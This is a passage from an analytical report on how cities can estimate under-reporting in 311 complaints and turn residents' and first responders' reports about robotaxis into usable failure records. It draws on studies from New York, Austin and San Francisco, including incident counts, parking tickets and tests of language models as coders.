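The method assumes that reports of an existing problem arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per day (a Poisson process). The average wait for the next report is then 1/λ days, however long the problem has existed. The time between the first and second reports therefore estimates the unrecorded time between the start of the problem and the first report. A problem lasting *T* days has a 1 − e^(−λ*T*) chance of being reported at least once.

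Suppose two districts each have three fallen branches in the log.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days from first report to inspection | 4 + 6 + 10 = 20 | 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 |
| Duplicate reports | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Reporting rate | 0.2 a day | 0.05 a day |
| Average delay before the first report | 5 days | 20 days |
| Chance of any report if a branch lies there for 14 days | 94% | 50% |
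| Estimated real number of branches | 3.2 | 6.0 |

The two logs look the same, but District B probably had almost twice as many branches. Its rate is little more than a guess because it rests on one duplicate. Liu and colleagues had much more data, with 81,638 incidents drawn from 223,416 requests about street trees to New York's parks department between 2017 and 2020.

A hazardous tree in poor condition waits an estimated 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less urgent damage to sidewalks and sewers, the estimated delays are 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Raw totals would give the opposite impression, since the log held 90,930 requests from Queens and 14,702 from Manhattan. Dividing by the number of trees would not fix this, because areas where people reported faster had, if anything, slightly fewer logged incidents per tree.

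Liu and colleagues tested their model's predictions of reporting delays on trees that fell when Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on August 4, 2020. The storm gave many incidents the same known starting time. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents it was only 0.20. The method can therefore be used to compare districts, but not to estimate how late a particular complaint is.

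### Ten-minute stalls and noisy depots

A fallen tree stays put until someone removes it, but a stalled robotaxi may drive off after ten minutes. Suppose people on a busy street report a stalled car twice an hour on average. A ten-minute stall then has a 28% chance of being reported at least once and a 4% chance of being reported more than once. A hundred such stalls would produce about five duplicate reports.

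Five duplicates are too few, because chance alone would often move the estimate up or down by almost half. A city would need 100 duplicates to cut that error to about 10%, which would take about 2,000 stalls in each district it wanted to compare. San Francisco counted only six reported incidents citywide on the Saturday before its blackout.

The city also doesn't know when the reporting period for a stalled robotaxi ends, because only the operator knows when the car moved. For a tree, the city can use the inspection date, because the tree is still there. San Francisco reviews robotaxi reports within five business days, according to its page *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, and by then the car is gone. Using the review date would add days in which no one could have reported the stall, and the estimated reporting rate would fall close to zero. The method also assumes that people report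 a problem only while it lasts, but some witnesses file the form after they get home.

Noise at a robotaxi depot can go on for months and draw dozens of reports, and people tend to report what happens near their homes. Kontokosta and Hong describe a Boston study by O'Brien in which over 80% of registered 311 users reported problems within 150 meters of where they lived. But neighbors who lose sleep over the same depot talk to each other, and one may call because another did. Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not easily handle problems whose witnesses are likely to communicate. At a depot, it would count one organized street as many independent witnesses and overestimate how quickly people report.

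The method may work better on a failure mode than on a single stall. Suppose an update causes robotaxis to stop at the same intersection 20 times a week, and people report 5% of the stops. Reports then arrive about once a week for as long as the fault exists. The later reports aren't strictly duplicates, since they concern different cars, and the city can't tell from their rate whether stops are frequent or people are likely to report them. But if the city recognized that the reports describe the same fault, it could use the rate to estimate how long the fault had probably existed before the first report, in this case about a week.

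### Using reports from neighboring areas

Reports from nearby areas can sometimes make up for missing ones. If every area around a neighborhood reports flooding after a storm and the neighborhood itself does not, it probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) applies this idea to New York, using a model in which a census tract is more likely to have flooded if its neighbors did. In the model, the probability that a flooded tract produces a report depends on its population, income, racial composition and other characteristics.

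If *p* is the probability of flooding judged from the neighbors, then for a tract with no report,

> probability of flooding = *p*(1 − ψ) ÷ [*p*(1 − ψ) + 1 − *p*]

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that there was no flood in places where people usually report them. If the probability of a flood is 60% before considering reports, a lack of reports lowers it to 23% where people report 80% of floods, but only to 55% where they report 20%.

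Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to flood reports from roughly the first four hours of Hurricane Ida in 2021, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had reported, and predicted which tracts would report over the following days. Given one tract that later reported and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly 68% of the time, compared with 63% to 65% for simpler methods. A version that gave every tract the same reporting rate did just as well, so accounting for demographics did not improve the predictions. It did change which unreported tracts the city would inspect first, favoring areas with more non-white residents and fewer high school graduates. The researchers had no independent flood records to check whether those tracts had flooded. Pooling data from three storms, they estimated that reporting rates were on average 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents, 18% higher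 than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents.

For robotaxis, the approach suits a blackout, which knocks out traffic signals across many adjoining blocks. It is much less suited to a stall at one badly marked construction site, because the next block may have no such site. The model also assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen. That is reasonable for floods, but residents may report a robotaxi as stuck when it is waiting legally for a passenger.

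These studies disagree too much to take a correction from one and apply it to robotaxi complaints. In New York, for example, they found differences in reporting that ran in opposite directions.

| Neighborhood has | Street trees (Liu and colleagues) | Five inspected subjects (Balachandar and colleagues) | Floods (Agostini and colleagues) | Heating (Boxer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people or higher density | More reporting | More | More | Not a predictor |
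| Higher income or rent | More | More | More | Less |
| More white residents | More | More | More | Not a predictor; more reporting with more Black residents |
| More renters | More | More | Less | Not a predictor |
| Older residents | Less | More | Unclear | Less |

For problems that people encounter mainly in public places, a category that includes stalled cars, density and income each affect reporting in the same direction across studies. The effects of age and renting vary between studies, so a city that weighted its robotaxi complaints by either could make the bias worse.

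### Language, disability and trust

Demographic patterns do not explain why people don't report problems. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a paper on New York's complaint systems, names digital literacy, language access and trust in government as factors. These are plausible causes, but the studies above mostly infer them from who lives in an area rather than measuring them.

Language can be a barrier to reporting. The Spanish version of San Francisco's page *Report autonomous vehicle incidents* has some headings in Spanish but gives the instructions in English. A resident who can't read them can still call 311, but has to know that the city wants reports about driverless cars.

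Disability does not appear among the main predictors in any of the New York studies, although it may matter more for robotaxis than for trees. A car that stops across a curb ramp slightly annoys most pedestrians but blocks someone in a wheelchair. The city asks for the company's name or a license plate, which a blind pedestrian may be unable to give. It does take reports by phone and TTY, a text service for people who are deaf or have difficulty speaking. But without data on who uses these channels, nobody can tell how many such incidents go unreported.

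Trust depends partly on what people expect to happen after they report a problem. One version of *Report autonomous vehicle incidents* told residents that the city would collect reports for data analysis and that "no immediate action will be taken." This was accurate, since the city can't order a robotaxi to move, but it gave busy people little reason to fill out the form. People also get used to problems. Kontokosta and Hong point out that someone who often sees rodents in their building may be less likely to complain than someone who sees one for the first time. If residents come to accept stalled robotaxis in the same way, reports will fall even if the cars do not improve.

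### When reporting habits change

When a city compares a district's complaints with that district's past complaints, a constant reporting bias largely cancels out, but a change in residents' reporting habits can look exactly like a change in how the cars behave.

Publicity can change how readily residents report problems. After Tropical Storm Isaias, New Yorkers reported fallen trees somewhat sooner than Liu and colleagues' model predicted. The researchers attribute this to the amount of damage and the city's requests that people report it. A new reporting tool can have a similar effect. Boston redesigned its 311 app in 2015, and many residents of the Jamaica Plain neighborhood adopted it, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*.

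No comparable measurement exists of how robotaxi news affects resident complaints in San Francisco, but an effect is plausible. The death of KitKat, a corner-store cat, in the fall of 2025 became a rallying point against driverless cars. The Frisc noted that the public might never have learned of it without bystanders. Someone who read about KitKat and then saw a stalled Waymo may have been more likely to report it than they would have been a month earlier.

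SFMTA (2023) presented monthly counts of reported incidents as possible "leading indicators," measures that change before serious crashes do, and drew some of the incidents from the press and social media. These sources depend heavily on luck and might miss an event that nobody films. In January, Fortune (2023) reproduced a tweet about six Cruise cars that had stopped at an intersection for 20 minutes. The public heard about it because someone filmed the cars and that person's friend, Jose Fermoso, posted the video.

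Changes in record-keeping are harder for outsiders to notice. An October 2022 directive to San Francisco's transit staff, for example, became public in April 2023, when Paresh Dave reported in Wired on surveillance videos of robotaxis disrupting buses and trains. Ionescu (2023) summarized that story in *Driverless Cars Blocking Buses, Traffic in San Francisco*. According to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Watch What Happens When A Self-Driving Car Clogs Up San Francisco Streets*, SFMTA told staff to keep better records of incidents with autonomous vehicles and to use the term "driverless car" for "near-misses, collisions or other incidents resulting in transit delay." Wired found 12 such reports in logs that began in September 2022, and obtained video of eight incidents.

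Twelve reports are too few to show how much the directive raised the count, but an example shows how it could. Suppose robotaxis delayed four buses a month both before and after the October directive. Before it, staff logged two of the four delays, and only one entry contained the words "driverless car." Afterward, they logged all four and used that term in every entry. A search for the term would find one incident a month before the directive and four a month after it, although the number of delays had not changed.

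One of the three extra incidents a month comes from wording, and a researcher could correct for it by searching older entries for "Waymo," "Cruise" or "AV." The other two come from more thorough logging, and a researcher can't recover similar incidents from before the directive because staff never logged them. Robotaxi traffic was also growing, so part of any increase would have been real. Comparing the entries with 911 calls from the same months could help, since the directive did not apply to the public. The directive improved later warnings, because a new problem will show up sooner when staff log more incidents.

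The public form has changed in a similar way. The page described above was only for reporting incidents, while the city's *311 online services* page also accepts "feedback". A resident who dislikes driverless cars can now file a report without having seen one fail, so monthly totals from before and after the change do not measure the same thing.

Protesters can raise the number of complaints by causing stalls themselves. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless cars with traffic cones, as the public broadcaster KQED reported. A passerby's report of one of those cars would have been accurate about the blocked street but would have added no information about how the software handles ordinary traffic. A campaign can also raise the number by asking supporters to report every stall they see. Those reports may all be accurate and useful, but they make comparisons with earlier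 months misleading because people are reporting a larger share of the stalls.

One persistent caller can inflate a complaint count as much as a campaign can. If 24 of 30 complaints about a depot come from one household and the other six each come from a different one, only seven households have complained. New York's parks department gave Liu and colleagues anonymized caller details so that they could remove such repeats. In San Francisco, giving an email address is optional, so some repeats would be impossible to spot. Repeat complaints are still useful because 24 dated reports from one household may be the best available record of which nights were noisy.

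### Late warnings and false ones

Low reporting mainly delays a warning, and a rule that waits for several reports makes the delay longer. Suppose a new fault causes 20 stalls a week in each of two districts. Residents report 5% of the stalls in the first district, or one a week, and 1% in the second, or one every five weeks. A city that investigates after five reports would act after about five weeks in the first and 25 weeks in the second. If the fault causes a crash in week ten, only the first district gets a warning in time.

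| Source of bias | Effect on a warning | What a city can do |
|---|---|---|
| Residents seldom report | Late | Compare the district with its own past and investigate after fewer reports |
| Many cars on the road when few people are out | Late | Analyze night and day separately, if operators share their hours |
| Instructions in the wrong language, or a form some people can't use | Late or missing | Fix the form; past reports can't be recovered |
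| Residents get used to stalls | Late, or a false impression of improvement | Check against a source that doesn't depend on residents |
| News coverage or a new app | False rise, but possibly more real incidents found | Check whether unrelated 311 complaints rose too, and when the incidents happened |
| New label or staff directive | False rise | Recode old entries and mark the date of the change |
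| Protesters stop the cars | False sign of a software fault | Ask what was in front of or on the car |
| One persistent caller | False rise | Count callers as well as complaints |

The night-time bias could be large. In 2023, Cruise had 100 cars on San Francisco's streets during the day and 300 at night, according to KQED, so more of its cars were out when fewer people were around to see them.

Cities can also give more weight to reports from places where people seldom complain. Kontokosta and Hong tested this on potholes in Kansas City. If the city assigned repairs by complaints alone, the poorest quarter of neighborhoods would get 413 repairs and the richest quarter 401. If it adjusted for reporting habits, the poorest quarter would get 626 and the richest 320. But the adjustment relied on the inspectors' pavement scores, and no such scores exist for robotaxi stalls.

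Weighting reports also means acting on less evidence. If each report from the second district counted as five, the city would act after about five weeks there too, but on a single report from someone who might have mistaken a legal stop for a stall. Weighting can't help if nobody in a district reports anything. To find out what is happening there, the city would have to send someone to watch a sample of streets or get the stoppage records from the operator.

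## Turning a complaint into a record of a failure

During an Austin City Limits Music Festival, a resident complained to the city that a Waymo robotaxi was speeding near pedestrians downtown. The car "never slowed as it passed through the pedestrians and by me," the resident wrote, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis*. The resident added that Waymo's cars fail to evaluate unusual road conditions. The complaint combines an observation with a guess about the car's speed and a theory about its software.

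Before the city can count this message as evidence of a failure, someone has to find any other reports of the same event, establish the time and place, identify the operator and decide whether the car did anything wrong. If it did, they also have to assign a failure mode and a severity.

### Austin's dashboard

Austin has tracked problems with driverless cars since 2023 and publishes them on an online dashboard. Transportation staff compile the entries from other city departments and 311 requests. They update the dashboard on Mondays, so a complaint made on a Tuesday takes at least six days to appear. The city warns that it has not validated the entries, and it leaves out events reported only on social media. According to The Texas Tribune, the entries include collisions, near misses, blocked traffic, cars that ignored police directions and other safety concerns.

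The city had 73 complaints by December 2024. Police and fire officials made 31 of them, and residents or other city employees made the rest. Staff had labeled nearly 30% as near misses. By March 2026 the total was 230, so the pace had risen from about four a month to about ten. Waymo was expanding its Austin service during that time, so the rise doesn't show that the cars were driving worse.

The dashboard is a poor guide to crashes. For 2024, the city recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car, while the Tribune counted somewhat fewer than two dozen federal reports for Austin. The dashboard is useful mainly for its other categories, which operators don't have to report to NHTSA.

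Some complaints may never reach the right category. Austin asks residents to choose "Non-Emergency Vehicle Issues" in its 311 system, a name that doesn't mention driverless cars. *Improving San José 311 Efficiency* (Zhao, 2024) reports that residents filed about a third of the city's 537,636 requests from 2018 to 2020 under "Other Issues", and that 15 employees had to route them by hand. The city then used software that groups texts by topic to find missing categories, which cut the share of 2018–2023 requests without a category from 30% to 6%. Those figures measure only whether a request got a category, and some of the categories may be wrong.

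### One event or several

Staff can overstate the problem by counting two reports of the same stalled car as separate failures, or miss a repeated failure by merging reports of two different cars.

Researchers face the same matching problem when two databases share no case number. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) matched 5,587 police descriptions of fatal crashes in Arkansas to the state's coded crash records. A match required the same date, times within five minutes and similar street names. Only 86 descriptions had more than one possible match, but 1,160 had no record within five minutes on the right day.

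Robotaxi complaints would be harder to match than records of fatal crashes, which are rare and have a time written down by police. The cars in a fleet look alike, and a resident may file a complaint hours later. Suppose one resident reports a Waymo stuck at a corner at 9:05 p.m. and another reports one there at 9:40. They may have seen one car that blocked the corner for 35 minutes or two cars that each stopped briefly. License plate numbers would show whether it was the same car. Without them, staff should link the reports as possible duplicates and keep both.

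Formal databases both duplicate incidents and merge separate ones. Federal crash data can contain several reports of the same crash, and the details may at first be incomplete or unverified, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). OECD's *Tesla and Waymo Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes and Disruptions* (2026) combines two companies' crashes in Austin with a disrupted construction site in Nashville.

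NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers, offers a better model. Its analysts merge reports of the same event into one record but attach the second reporter's account. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) found such an account in 7,637 of 89,194 records. Software trained on the main accounts did much worse on the second ones, but the gap fell to about zero when the second account was nearly as long as the first, probably because short accounts leave things out. A city that keeps only the first complaint may therefore discard the most complete one. It would also lose the duplicate counts that Liu and colleagues' method needs to estimate reporting rates.

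Each record needs both the time a car stalled and the time the complaint arrived, because a 311 system logs only the arrival time. The gap between them matters most when staff check a complaint against a short event, such as a ten-minute stop.

### Whose car it was

Austin lists six companies that are mapping, testing or carrying passengers in the city, and a witness may know only that the car had no driver. If staff guess the wrong company, they send the complaint to one that can't fix the problem and count it against the wrong fleet.

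Knowing the operator can also change how a trend is interpreted. Austin had received 40 of its 73 complaints by the fall of 2023, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles*, and the other 33 arrived over the following year or so. Cruise, which paused operations at the end of 2023, accounted for 53 of the complaints, and Waymo for 19. Much of the drop probably came from having fewer Cruise cars on the street rather than from better performance.

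### Whether the car did anything wrong

Residents complain about robotaxis for three reasons. Some report a malfunction, meaning behavior that breaks a traffic rule or that the operator did not intend, such as stopping in a travel lane for no reason. Others report behavior that is lawful but annoying. One Austin resident complained that a Waymo's red rear lights shone through the bedroom blinds all night, which could happen with a legally parked car that is working properly. Still others object to driverless cars however well they drive.

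The best published evidence on this mix comes from San Francisco. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analyzed 325 comments (2,283 sentences) that locals sent to the California Public Utilities Commission about paid robotaxi service. Software counted a sentence under a theme if it contained at least two keywords from that theme's list. Most of the themes fit the three groups above reasonably well, though Nordhoff did not sort them that way.

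| Group | Themes, with number of sentences |
|---|---|
| Possible malfunction | Conflicts with other road users (76), blocked traffic (52), unpredictable driving (26), illegal driving (0) |
| Possibly lawful behavior or design | No eye contact or gestures (76), poor access for people with disabilities (51) |
| Objection to the technology or how the state governs it | Privacy (42), lack of public consent (25), pollution (21), lost jobs (19), harm to public transit (17), liability (16) |

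By this rough sorting, a little over a third of the matches concern possible malfunctions. The share is probably higher in 311 complaints, because people filing them are asked what happened, while the commission asked people for their opinion of the service.

The study is good evidence of what people complain about, but its counts are unreliable evidence of how often they do. The software found no sentences about illegal driving, yet Nordhoff quotes several, including "I encountered a Cruise car that ran a stop sign." The keyword list for that theme included running red lights but not stop signs. The software counted only one sentence that praised the cars' safety, although the study quotes eight comments that do.

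Many comments belong in more than one group. One person strongly opposed the cars and had jumped out of their way twice. If staff file that message only as opposition, they lose two possible near misses. Someone who dislikes robotaxis can still describe one accurately, so staff should classify each event in a message rather than the person who sent it. They should also separate firsthand accounts from hearsay. Another commenter had only heard that the cars had killed small dogs, and that comment adds no new incident to the record.

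Even a clear sighting may not settle whether a car malfunctioned. Two Austin police officers reported that a Waymo failed to yield to them although they were in uniform and had their lights and sirens on. Waymo said its cars can stop when officers use appropriate hand signals, so whether this car malfunctioned may depend on what signals the officers gave. Similarly, the resident in the festival complaint said the car was speeding, but a car can drive through a crowd below the speed limit and still be going too fast. Staff need to be able to enter "unclear" until they can tell from the operator's logs what happened.

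A 911 call about a robotaxi may not concern its driving. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes emergency calls prompted by passengers who fell asleep on the way home. A search of dispatch logs for "Waymo" would count those calls along with calls about stalled cars.

Tickets avoid much of this uncertainty because an officer has already decided which rule the car broke. *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company had received 64 fines for parking in these zones by July 2026. Such fines can document a repeated fault even if no resident complains.

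### Residents and first responders

Reports from police and firefighters tend to contain more of what a record needs. On September 13, 2023, Austin fire officials reported that people and cars had "confused" five Cruise vehicles at East 12th and Trinity Streets, an intersection closed to help a concert crowd leave. The vehicles stayed stuck until a call to the company let people at the scene steer them out by hand. That report includes the date, place, operator, number of vehicles, likely trigger and outcome. The published part of the festival complaint includes only the operator and a rough idea of the time, place and behavior.

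First responders also stay until the street is clear. Four days earlier, a possibly drunk driver had run a stop sign and hit a Cruise car. The robotaxi hadn't caused the crash, but Cruise employees couldn't switch it to manual mode afterward, so the city had to call a tow truck. A passing resident might have reported the crash but missed the failed switch to manual mode, which was the only part of the incident that revealed a problem with the robotaxi.

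Residents are better placed than fire crews to report problems that last. A crew would not know that a parked car's lights had shone into a bedroom night after night.

An officer's report can contain predictions and opinions as well as facts. An officer escorting a charity walk wrote that a driverless car "would have possibly hit the walkers" if the officer had not stepped in front of it. That is a prediction, and the car might have stopped by itself. In the same entry, the officer wrote that dealing with the cars was "getting ridiculous." Frustration can affect what officers bother to report, as it can for residents.

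The city's labels also group different kinds of incidents together. Austin labeled as "near misses" two cases in which driverless cars hindered fire engines, the same label it would use for a car that almost hit a pedestrian. The nearly 30% of complaints with this label are therefore not all near collisions.

No one has measured whether residents or first responders describe robotaxi failures more accurately. The closest comparison comes from aircraft repair. Ihshaish and colleagues trained software on different written accounts of the same cockpit display repairs to identify which part GE Aerospace had replaced. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common categories equally, was 0.33 with the customer's complaint and 0.78 with the technician's report. The technician had already diagnosed the fault, so the report contained information the customer did not have.

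A firefighter's report may be more complete than a resident's, but both describe the car from the outside, so the firefighter is more like the customer than the technician.

### Failure mode and severity

Engineers usually classify failures by their internal cause. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorted reports of automated driving systems disengaging and attributed 21% to planning, 17% to perception and 11% to control. Witnesses can't make these distinctions, because a robotaxi that doesn't slow for a pedestrian may have failed to detect the person or may have detected them and predicted their path wrongly.

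The cause may even lie outside the car. The Dallas Observer (2026) found two entries for that year on Austin's dashboard about cars that failed to stop for school buses. The Tribune reported that in one such case in January, federal investigators found that a remote assistant had wrongly told a Waymo it could pass, though to a bystander this would have looked like a software error.

A complaint record should define the failure mode by what the car did and under what conditions, and leave the cause blank until the operator supplies it. "Blocked traffic" is too broad, because it covers cars that stop for traffic cones, dark signals and crowds. "Got stuck at East 12th and Trinity" is too narrow to match an event anywhere else. "Enters an intersection closed for a crowd and cannot leave" is specific enough to investigate and can still match events at other locations.

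Each record needs two severity entries, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could have occurred. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin that killed three people. The ambulance took another route, and a police officer moved the Waymo within two minutes of arriving. Officials said the blockage had not significantly hindered the response. This event would rate as minor on a scale of actual harm but very serious on a scale of possible harm. If the city keeps only one score, its severity trend will depend on which kind of harm each employee had in mind.

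People also disagree when they code safety reports. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) compared how three reviewers independently coded 232 aviation reports. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.86 for whether a report mentioned a technical factor and 0.69 for whether it mentioned a consequence. For contributing factors it was only 0.06, even though the reviewers gave the same answer in 95% of reports. That shared answer was always "none", so the three never all agreed that there was a contributing factor. Two city employees coding robotaxi complaints could likewise agree on "no injury" almost every time and still disagree about every serious case, so a city should check agreement on the rare categories separately.

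### Language models as coders

Austin's 230 complaint entries since 2023 amount to fewer than two a week, so the city doesn't need software to read them. Software would be more useful for finding robotaxi complaints that residents had filed in the wrong place. New York's 311 system handles over 3 million requests a year from 16 agencies, and its free-text field is often hard to process automatically, according to *Principles for Open Data Curation* (2025).

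Even a very accurate search produces many false matches among millions of requests. Suppose 500 of 3 million requests concern robotaxis, and the software finds all of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others. It would return about 3,500 requests, about 3,000 of them false matches. Staff would still have to read all 3,500, though that is far easier than reading 3 million.

The Arkansas study is the most useful recent test of whether language models can fill in the fields of a record. Bharati and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, police descriptions of 4,194 crashes. The descriptions averaged 35 words, about the length of a short complaint. The models had to code six facts about each crash and answer "unknown" if the text did not support an answer. The table shows how often their answers matched the official database, and how often the most common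 code would have matched if chosen every time.

| Fact to code | Six language models | Most common code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved | 58–98% | 87% |
| Manner of crash | 53–79% | 55% |
| Type of intersection | 0.5–44% | 80% |
| Whether it was related to a work zone | 0.2–9% | 98% |
| Road surface | 0.8–1.4% | 84% |
| Light | 0.5–0.6% | 55% |

The figures are low mostly because the models answered "unknown" more than half the time. When they did give an answer, it matched the database in 88% to 95% of cases. The officers probably mentioned a cyclist whenever there was one but seldom wrote that the road was dry or that there was no work zone, though the study did not check this. After correcting for chance, a simple set of keyword rules did about as well as the best model, with a kappa of 0.26 against 0.28.

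The facts missing from a complaint about a robotaxi may be the important ones, since a coned-off lane or a dark street can explain why the car stopped. A city that knows the time and place can fill in some of them without using the complaint text, by working out whether it was dark and looking up its own roadwork permits.

Other studies also suggest that software is better at identifying stated events than at inferring causes. In *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model judged whether Kentucky crashes had resulted from earlier ones and was right 93% of the time without task-specific training. In *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2022), Jonk, de Vries and colleagues found that an older kind of model assigned exactly the right event categories, such as "bird strike", to 70% of Canadian aviation reports,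 but exactly the right human factors, such as "confusion", to only 20% of NASA reports. They suspected that the analysts who labeled the NASA reports often disagreed with each other. According to *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025), a newer model trained for a similar task got all the human factors right in 18% of accidents and at least partly right in 88%.

Software can still be more accurate than busy staff. In *AI Appeals Processor*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested several models on messages from Russian citizens to a government agency. The best model identified the type of message correctly 82% of the time, compared with 67% for individual employees. In a sample of 100 errors by the model that the agency used, 42 involved messages with two purposes, such as reporting a broken elevator and asking for its repair. Robotaxi complaints that combine a sighting with an objection would cause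 the same problem if the software could assign only one label.

Choosing a better model may matter less than getting better information. In the aircraft repair study, switching models changed the score by at most 0.09, while using the technician's account instead of the customer's changed it by 0.46. Ihshaish and colleagues caution that they did not test whether asking customers for more detail would raise the score.

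None of these studies used residents' complaints about robotaxis. Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues applied language models to vehicle owners' complaints to NHTSA, but the models summarized groups of complaints that a statistical test had already flagged. The closest study is *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, which used language models to find unusual situations in NHTSA's reports of automated-vehicle crashes. Companies file those reports, which cover only crashes.

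It is therefore unknown how well a model can tell a stalled robotaxi from one waiting legally for a passenger, or recognize when two residents are describing the same car. A model might also fill gaps with plausible details, such as a street name the resident never gave. Austin's log is large enough for a first test. Two people could separately code the same 230 entries, and the city could then compare a model's answers for each field with theirs and with those of simple keyword rules. The city would need the operators' records for at least some of the events to check whether the people were right.

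### A minimal record

A usable record separates what the witness saw from what staff concluded and allows "unknown" in any field. The example below uses the published part of the festival complaint. The city's copy may contain more.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original text | The resident's full message, unedited |
| Reports merged | One, from a resident |
| Time of event | During the festival; day and hour unknown |
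| Time of report | Unknown |
| Place | Downtown Austin; street unknown |
| Operator and vehicle | Waymo, according to the witness; license plate unknown |
| What the witness saw | A car with a passenger did not slow as it passed through pedestrians |
| Conditions | Festival crowd |
| Type of complaint | Possible malfunction |
| Failure mode | Does not slow for pedestrians on a crowded street |
| Actual harm | None reported |
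| Possible harm | Injury to a pedestrian |
| Cause | Unknown until the operator supplies it |
| Verification | None |

This record is too vague for Waymo to find the car in its logs. If the 311 form had required a street and an approximate time, the company could have looked for it.

The conditions field may be the most useful one for spotting a pattern. On October 19, 2024, Austin police reported that one Waymo had driven past security near a college football game and that another had blocked an escorted bus near the campus. The first report fits the dashboard's category for ignored police directions and the second fits blocked traffic, while the festival complaint might count as a near miss. The conditions field would show that all three happened around large events, and the city could ask Waymo how its cars handle such events.

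## Finding a warning in complaint counts

Once staff have sorted complaints by failure mode, a city can count them by week or month and look for a rise. But the count also rises when operators put more cars on the road, or when residents become more willing to call. Dividing by miles driven removes the effect of extra cars, but only if the mileage covers the same cars, streets and dates as the complaints, which it seldom does.

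### San Francisco in early 2023

SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) gives the number of reported incidents for the first four months of that year.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 19 | 19 | 59 | 57 |
| Waymo | 5 | 10 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 29 | 93 | 87 |

The total for March and April was 3.4 times the total for January and February. Both companies were expanding, so some of the rise came from extra driving. The Frisc found that Cruise had told the state it drove 17,909 miles in March, while Waymo had reported 73,795. That is one reported incident every 304 miles for Cruise and every 2,170 miles for Waymo.

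The Cruise figure is misleading because the miles come from reports to the CPUC, which cover only passenger service, while the city counted incidents involving any driverless car. By SFMTA's figures, at most 16% of Cruise's driving between June 2022 and February 2023 fell under CPUC permits. The companies' total mileage is also uncertain. In September 2023, SFCTA (2023) put Cruise's total in the city at 3 million miles and Waymo's at 1 million, against more than 600 incidents. Seven weeks later, SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) cited media reports of 5 million miles each. The combined rate was about 150 incidents per million miles if the September totals are right, or about 60 if the later ones are.

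The growth in miles is easier to estimate. Cruise reached its first million driverless miles in February 2023 and expected to reach two million by the middle of the year (Cruise, 2023). If its miles doubled every four or five months, it drove 1.3 to 1.4 times as far in March and April as in January and February. Statewide, driverless test miles in 2023 were over five times the previous year's, which suggests a similar pace (Carrier Management, 2024). Cruise's reported incidents tripled over those months, from 38 to 116, so by this estimate its incidents per mile slightly more than doubled. Waymo's incidents rose from 15 to 64, but without its mileage for January and February, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from extra driving.

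The doubling in Cruise's count could mean that the cars had begun to fail in new ways. SFMTA listed kinds of incident it had not seen before that year, such as cars entering construction zones and crime scenes. It could also mean that the streets had become harder to drive on. On March 21, two Cruise cars drove through closure tape, and one got tangled in Muni power lines that a storm had brought down. Changes in recording and publicity could also have raised the count.

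Exposure also varies by hour. SFMTA found that 62% of Cruise incidents with a known time happened between 7 p.m. and midnight, but could not tell whether the cars had trouble in the dark or drove more then. KQED reported that Cruise ran 100 cars by day and 300 by night. Those figures are from later in 2023, but they allow a rough check. If the larger fleet ran from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., the night accounted for 75% of vehicle-hours and 81% of incidents, so exposure explains nearly all the difference between night and day. It doesn't explain why there were more than four times as many incidents per hour before midnight as after. A likelier reason is that most potential witnesses were asleep after midnight.

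### Waymo's parking tickets

Parking tickets don't depend on residents reporting problems, so they avoid some of the bias in 311 reports. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) gives 589 tickets for 2024, 4,178 for 2025 and 4,131 for 2026 through July 19. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) says tickets increased in line with the fleet, but fleet growth explains only part of the increase.

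Waymo's published total of driverless miles in the Bay Area was 53.5 million through December 2025 and 82.4 million through June 2026. The year-end totals for 2023 and 2024 are estimates. Carscoops put the total at over 10 million in September 2024, and EVMagz put it at 29.9 million in June 2025, which suggests 14 to 17 million at the end of 2024. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, counted just under a million by August 2023. The table uses an assumed total of two million for the end of 2023 and extends the 2026 mileage to July 19 at the daily rate from January through June.

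| Period | Tickets | Estimated miles | Tickets per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 12–15 million | 39–49 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 36.5–39.5 million | 106–114 |
| 2026, to July 19 | 4,131 | 32 million | about 130 |

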